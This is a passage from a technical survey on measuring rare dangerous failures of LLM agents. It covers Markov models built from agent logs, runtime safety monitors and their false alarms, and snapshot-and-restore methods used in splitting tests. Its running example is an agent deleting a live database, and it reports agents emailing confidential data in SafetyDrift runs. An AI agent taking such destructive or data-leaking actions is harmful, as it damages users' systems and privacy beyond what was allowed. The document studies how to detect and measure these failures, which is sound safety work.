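The tester therefore has to decide which differences to ignore. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for short summaries that can replace an agent's full history. A summary can change what the agent does next, so the paper treats matching the original agent's behaviour as impractical and requires only that the agent perform its tasks as well as before. This may be enough for a developer who wants a cheaper agent, but a one-in-a-million deletion hardly affects average performance.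 A summary could therefore meet this standard and still omit the detail that leads to the deletion.

A proof about an abstraction covers the real agent only if the abstraction allows everything the agent can do. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that treat the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", which means the checker assumes that the model might choose any available action at any time. This assumption is close to accurate, since a language model gives nearly every token some probability.

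An engineer can learn a lot about the software around the agent from such a check. Suppose the database server accepts a delete command only with an approval code from a person. The checker can examine every order in which the agent might request, receive and reuse codes, and might find that an old code still works on a different database. If it finds no way around the approval step, and the description of the server is correct, the agent can't delete the database without approval, however badly the language model behaves. But if the agent can delete the database directly, the checker will immediately return a counterexample in which the agent does so. The tester already knew this was possible and wanted to know how often it happens.

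*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) extends checks of this kind to safeguards that sometimes fail. The method calculates an upper limit on the probability that an agent breaks a policy, without assuming that the safeguards fail independently. If two detectors each miss 1% of personal data, they might always miss the same items, so the upper limit is 1% rather than the 0.01% that independence would give.

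### Models learned from logs

Testers can also build a finite model from an agent's logs and estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs. This could make rare failures much cheaper to measure. The agent described earlier makes six choices with ten options each and deletes the database only if it picks one particular option at each choice. In 1,000 runs, which would cost $20,000, it picks each dangerous option about 100 times. If a tester knows which options are dangerous and the choices are independent, multiplying the six observed frequencies gives a deletion rate of about one in a million with a relative error of only 23%, even though the tester would probably never have seen a deletion.

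The choices may not be independent, in which case multiplying their frequencies can give the wrong failure rate. Suppose each dangerous choice doubles the chance that the next one is dangerous. The true failure rate is then 32 in a million, but multiplying the frequencies gives about 1.7 in a million, which is 19 times too low. A Markov chain that recorded whether the last choice was dangerous would give the right rate, but it would make the same kind of error if the agent's behaviour depended on something earlier.

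Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built finite models from twelve public collections of agent logs. They arranged the logs in a tree, then merged all prefixes that end with the same kind of action. If an agent searches, edits and searches again, the two searches become one state and the path becomes a loop. The resulting models had only 7 to 43 states, yet they could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in logs not used to build them. They also rejected nearly all logs whose actions the researchers had shuffled, so they weren't simply accepting any sequence.

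The models also predicted the next action fairly well. On five of the collections, knowing the current state reduced the average uncertainty from 2.44 bits to 0.93, which is like going from 5.4 equally likely actions to about 1.9.

Predicting failures was harder. Checking whether a model could follow a log separated failed runs from successful ones no better than a coin toss. A classifier did much better when it also used details such as how often each state occurred, how long the messages were and how surprising the sequence was. Its AUROC, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss, reached 0.94 on one collection and 0.89 on the only one with safety labels. On software tasks, an alarm for use during runs did slightly worse than flagging every run, as measured by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The alarm scored 0.904, while flagging every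 run would have scored 0.914 because 84% of the runs failed.

Cho and colleagues' simplified models are unsuitable for very rare failures because they leave out any transition that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. If a million runs contained a single deletion, the model would probably omit it.

Merging states by the last action can also make a failure look rarer than it is. Suppose 1% of runs prepare the live database and the rest prepare a test copy. Every agent then connects to the database it prepared, and agents connected to the live one always delete it. The true rate of live deletions is 1%. But the merged model has a single "connect" state with a 1% chance of deletion, regardless of which database was prepared, so it gives a rate of 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model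 to sort the raw commands and outputs into categories, then merges states only if similar things tend to follow them. This could keep the two connections separate, but only if the logs contain enough examples to show the difference.

### Are agents' safety violations predictable?

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted a Markov chain to safety violations. They collected 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet in a simulated workplace. At each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. They combined these into five risk levels, from safe to violated. They counted any email the agent sent after reading confidential data as a violation, whatever it contained.

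A chain that used the last three levels predicted the next level correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a chain that used only the current level. A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one.

Even so, an alarm based on separate chains for four types of task caught 94.7% of violations in 72 held-out runs, with false alarms in 11.8% of the safe ones. Task type alone predicts violations about as well. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in violations, compared with 6 of the other 157. A tester who flagged every communication and data-handling run from the start, without watching what the agent did, would have caught 96.8% of all violations, with false alarms in 11.7% of safe runs.

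The same chain shows how a correct proof about a model can be wrong about the agent. Dhodapkar and Pishori prove that every agent eventually violates safety if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This result follows from the chain's design, because the risk level can never fall, it always has some chance of rising, and no state represents a finished task. They acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, and only 3% of the code-debugging runs ended in a violation.

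*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes checking whether a Markov chain fits the logs before relying on it. One check compares how long successful runs take in the chain and in the logs. Another tests whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions. The second check is essential because, on 15 artificial collections of logs where the previous state did matter, it rejected the chain every time and the first check never did. In a held-out test, the fitted chains predicted the share of runs that had succeeded by each step to within 5.3 percentage points. But a true Markov chain had generated those logs, and the paper says the result doesn't prove real agents behave like one.

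*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is a monitor that uses a learned chain to predict violations and step in before they happen. It describes each situation with yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and learns the transition probabilities from 30 runs per task. Without the monitor, a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 41% of tasks. When the monitor warned the agent of predicted danger, this fell to 14%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 59% to 48%. The predictions were far from precise. In a separate test on driving software, one alarm threshold gave no false alarms, but two stricter ones gave them in 75% and 100% of safe scenarios.

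Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the system and the kind of guarantee. The guarantee wouldn't cover errors caused by choosing the wrong facts.

Estimating probabilities for transitions missing from the logs is another source of error, and it matters more as failures get rarer. *ProbGuard* and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* both describe adding one imaginary observation to each possible transition so that none gets a probability of zero. If a state has occurred 10,000 times and has five possible successors, one that has never followed it gets a probability of one in 10,005. A tester who used this figure for the deletion would be relying on the imaginary observation, not on any deletion in the logs.

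A learned model may be more useful for directing a test than for replacing it. Weighted Ensemble, the method that copies unfinished runs from different bins, gives an unbiased estimate however the bins are chosen. A tester could use the states of a learned chain as bins and give more copies to those with a higher predicted chance of failure. The real agent would still carry out every continuation, so mistakes in the chain would make the estimate noisier but not biased.

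## Can a tester really return to an intermediate state?

Splitting assumes that a tester can stop a run, copy it and let each copy continue. This is easy for a chatbot, because the conversation so far is usually the whole state. The tester sends the same text to the model again and gets another reply. A software agent also changes the machine it works on, and cutting lines from the conversation history doesn't bring back a file the agent has deleted. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main difference between backtracking in early text-only tasks, which took almost no resources, and backtracking with a coding agent.

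### What a copy has to contain

Suppose the agent in the running example has just connected to the live database with elevated permissions at call 150, and the tester wants a thousand copies of this state.

| Part of the state | What can go wrong if the copy lacks it |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent doesn't know what it has done or why |
| Files | Scripts, packages and earlier edits are missing |
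| Running processes | Servers, open terminals and the connection to the database are gone |
| Databases | Changes by one copy show up in all the others |
| Clock | A login that was valid at call 150 has expired |
| Remote services | Emails and payments from later in the run already exist |

If all thousand copies share one database, the first copy to delete it ruins the test for the other 999.

The parts also have to come from the same moment. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that inspects a database from a Python session and then tries out different table layouts. If the tester copies only the database, the Python session still has the old layout in memory, and if the tester copies only the session, every copy's experiments change the same database. A correct copy therefore has to include everything the live session depends on, which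 can be hard to list in advance.

A tester can set the clock inside a sandbox (an isolated environment for the agent's commands) back to the time of the snapshot, but a remote server that checks a login still uses its own clock.

### Replaying commands or copying the machine

The simplest way to return to an intermediate state is to start a fresh environment and rerun the recorded commands up to that point. This needs no new output from the model, but it takes longer for later states, and a command may return something different the second time.

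A file snapshot avoids the repetition by saving the disk, but it doesn't save running programs. A process checkpoint saves the memory of running programs and a record of their open files. A virtual-machine snapshot can save the memory and disk of an entire simulated computer, including its operating system.

Dong and colleagues timed several of these methods on recorded runs of a bug-fixing agent that often returned to earlier states. The table gives the average time per save and per restore.

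| Method | What it brings back | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Copied files, with processes rebuilt by running the commands again | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| Process checkpoint and file copy | Files and the agent's processes | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| Virtual-machine snapshot (E2B) | The whole machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | The task's files and the agent's processes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

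DeltaBox, their own system, is fast because it saves only what has changed. On average, 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data changed between steps. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and starts a new one on top, so returning to an earlier state only requires switching layers. To save the processes, it keeps a paused copy in memory and clones it when the tester returns. If memory runs short, DeltaBox drops some paused copies and reloads them from disk when needed, which takes about 9 milliseconds.

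DeltaBox is fast, but it doesn't save the virtual machine's operating-system kernel or any files outside the task's own folder, and all copies of a run share that machine. This may rarely matter when an agent is fixing bugs. But in a safety test, the failure might be that the agent empties the wrong directory, and one copy could then delete a file that the others need. The runs in the comparison were also at most 15 steps deep, so the timings may not hold at call 150.

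Most testers don't need restores this fast. The ideal splitting budget for a one-in-a-million failure was 32,400 continuations. Restoring a state that many times would take about a minute with DeltaBox, under four hours with E2B and more than five days with replay. Even replay would take little more than an hour if the work were spread over a hundred machines. So it's usually better to choose the method that saves the most complete state.

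### When a partial snapshot is enough

A tester can save less of the state by restricting what the agent may do. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves only the disk and the conversation after each turn of a coding agent. The agent has to wait for each command to finish and can't leave anything running in the background, so everything that will affect the next turn is on the disk or in the conversation. The tester can therefore start a fresh virtual machine from the saved disk.

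They save only between turns because one turn can contain several commands. After the first command runs, the model has already chosen the rest, and no point in the conversation matches the partly changed disk.

But the restriction changes the agent being tested. An agent that isn't allowed to run background processes can't leave a cleanup job running overnight, so a test under these rules would miss any deletion such a job might cause.

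Testers need to save more state for agents that operate a phone or computer through its screen, because much of it is in the memory of a browser or app. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, used container checkpoints, which save the running processes and changed files of one isolated environment. In a simulated phone environment, restoring a checkpoint took 2.97 seconds, while replaying ten steps took 15.7 seconds. In a collection of computer tasks, the times were 3.21 and 11.3 seconds. If replay time grew in proportion, replaying 150 steps would take three to four minutes, and the result could still differ because pages load and animations finish at slightly different times.

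Chai and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a checkpoint closes existing network connections, so each copy has to open new ones. This would matter in the running example, because a copy that should be connected to the live database would have to reconnect and might then choose the test database. They compare what the agent sees and how the task scores before and after a restore, but this doesn't prove that the two states are the same, or guarantee the same future if outside services or delayed events are involved.

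The snapshots in *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) are the least complete in this group. They contain the working files and the transcript but no running processes or tool sessions. On average, they took 4.4 seconds to save and 9.7 seconds to restore. At that speed, saving after every call of a 200-call run would add almost 15 minutes. A tester can avoid most of this delay by saving only at a few planned checkpoints, or by saving while the agent waits for the model's next reply, as DeltaBox does.

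### What no snapshot can take back

A snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't include a customer's inbox or a bank's records. If a run sends an email at call 160 and the tester goes back to call 150, the email is still in the customer's inbox. If the tester then runs a thousand copies from call 150, each one may send another email.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, tried to make remote services return to an earlier state too. Their system puts a program between the agent and the service. Before the agent changes a row in a remote database, the program records the old values. To go back, it undoes the changes in reverse order by restoring those values. It rejects any request it can't undo. Saving and restoring both the local machine and a remote database this way added about 3% to the total time on 50 database tasks.

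So far the prototype handles only database commands. It also assumes that nobody else is using the same data, since another user's change could make the old values wrong.

Planarian has another limit that matters more for splitting. Undoing changes can return one run to an earlier state, but it can't give two copies of a run separate versions of a service at the same time. Guo, Chen and colleagues therefore block a copied run from using a remote service unless the service can create separate branches of its own data.

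Some databases can return to an intermediate state, but they may not handle many branches. Ang and colleagues simulated a tree search of 1,000 steps on two of them. Neon completed 3% of the steps because it limits how many branches can exist at once. DoltgreSQL slowed down as branches accumulated and had completed 17% by the two-hour time limit. A tester using splitting could ease the problem by running a few copies at a time and deleting each branch when its copy finishes.

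Refusing requests that can't be undone also makes the test less realistic. An agent that would have sent an email receives an error message instead, and may do something it would never do in ordinary use. The usual alternative is to simulate the service inside the sandbox, so that the snapshot includes it. No emails leave the sandbox, and every copy has its own inbox. But if the simulated service doesn't respond as the real one would, the measured failure rate will be wrong.

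Planarian also does not restore the agent's memory when it returns to an earlier state. The agent keeps its record of the failed attempt and receives a description of the restored state. This helps an agent learn from its mistakes, but a tester estimating a failure rate has to restore the conversation too. Otherwise the copy would have information about how the last attempt ended, which the original agent could not have had at call 150.

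### What reuse saves

Continuing a 200-call run from call 150 takes 50 calls, a quarter of the total. At ten cents per call, each continuation costs $5 plus the cost of the restore. A thousand continuations of one prefix cost about $5,000, plus $15 for the prefix, while a thousand full runs cost $20,000.

Skipping the first 150 calls can give at most that fourfold saving. Splitting saves much more because the tester doesn't have to find a rare prefix again.

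The $5 figure is based on late calls costing the same as early ones. Whether they do depends largely on caching. As a language model reads its context, it computes intermediate results for every token, and a server can store these so that the next call only has to process the new text. If the server has deleted the cache by the time the tester restores a run, the model has to read the whole context again. For a 100,000-token context, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens read, this adds ten cents to each continuation.

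Without a cache, the model would reread the whole context at every call. If the context grows steadily and reading it is the only cost, the cost of each call is proportional to its position in the run. The first 150 of the 200 calls then account for (150/200)², or 56%, of the total. The last 50 account for 44%, so a continuation costs $8.75 instead of $5.

A restored agent may also take longer to finish than the original would have. Akewar and Ranjan tested this on 12 bug-fixing tasks with runs of three or four long steps. They interrupted each run, restored it from different points and measured how long it took to finish. On the ten tasks the agent solved, restoring from the end of the first step preserved 157 seconds of work on average and saved 100 seconds compared with starting over. Restoring one step later preserved another 42 seconds of work but saved no measurable additional time.

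Their explanation is that the restored agent works out again what to do instead of picking up where it left off. Across all 12 tasks, runs restored after the second step needed another 103 seconds on average, although the remaining steps had taken only about 15 seconds in the original runs. This comparison is rough because the restored runs came from a different mix of tasks. The extra time matters more for estimating a failure rate than for recovering from a crash, because it may mean that the restored agent is behaving differently from the original. The missing processes and tool sessions could be one reason, but the experiment doesn't test this.

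Liu, Wang and colleagues report much larger savings, but their method did more than restore old states. After a failed attempt at a coding task, the model read the results of the failed tests, chose where to go back to and wrote the first new action. Five models solved more tasks this way than with four fresh attempts, using 32% to 52% as many tokens.

Most of the benefit of restarting came from the guidance, which suggested a first action. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 65 of 113 tasks at its first attempt, and three more fresh attempts at each solved 29 of those. When the model restarted from chosen points without a suggested first action, 183 restarts solved only about eight. A restarted run keeps the work from before the snapshot, including any mistakes. This is a drawback for a developer who wants the agent to succeed, but useful to a tester looking for failures. But the suggested action would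 be a problem for that tester, because the original agent might almost never have chosen it.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

Even with a complete snapshot, two runs resumed from it will usually end differently. Most of the variation comes from the random sampling of tokens. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, but the output can still vary because of how computers round numbers.

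The order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the result. A computer that keeps eight digits calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 as 0, because it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 before it subtracts. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1.

A server usually processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers inside the model. This can slightly change how the results are rounded. Many large models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one ranks higher. Once the two runs produce different tokens, their contexts differ and they can drift further apart.

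Over a long run, rounding is likely to change at least one token. If it changes one token in 10,000 on average, a run of 20,000 tokens would come out the same only about 14% of the time.

A model's operator can prevent these differences by making the server do its additions in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This tends to slow the model down, because servers normally use whichever order is fastest for each batch. An outside tester often can't request a fixed order. Akewar and Ranjan couldn't even set a random seed for the coding agent they used, so they repeated their measurements.

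### Exact replay and fresh continuation

How much this matters depends on why the tester wants to go back. An engineer investigating a deleted database may want to see that exact run again. The engineer can make everything deterministic, including the model, the tools and the timing, as the aircraft simulations did by reusing their random seeds. It's usually easier to record every model output and tool result and play them back in order, which doesn't require running the model.

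A recording only shows what happened, however. If an engineer removes one condition at a time to see which ones the failure depends on, the recorded outputs no longer apply after each change, so the engineer has to generate new continuations from the altered state.

Splitting doesn't need exact replay either. Each copy has to continue with the same probabilities as the original run, but the copies can end differently. Making the model fully deterministic would make splitting useless, because a thousand copies with the same seed would all end the same way.

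If a simulated user or tool runs inside the sandbox, a very complete snapshot also saves the state of its random number generator, so every copy will draw the same sequence of numbers. The tester has to give each copy a new seed after restoring it.

An incomplete snapshot is more dangerous because it can change the probabilities without any visible error. In the permissions example, suppose half of the deletions happen through a connection the agent opened before the snapshot. If restoring the run closes that connection and the agent reconnects to the test database, those deletions no longer happen. The tester will estimate a failure rate of one in two million instead of one in a million, and running more copies will only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

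To look for such errors, a tester can save a run at call 150, then continue both the original and a restored copy. If restoring works correctly, then over many pairs the originals and copies should give up, finish the task and make common mistakes equally often. If restoring raised the rate of some common mistake from 30% to 40%, about 350 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the change, at a cost of just under $9,000 ($25 per pair). But the originals and copies could match on every common outcome and still differ in how often the deletion happens, because it is far too rare to appear in 350 pairs.
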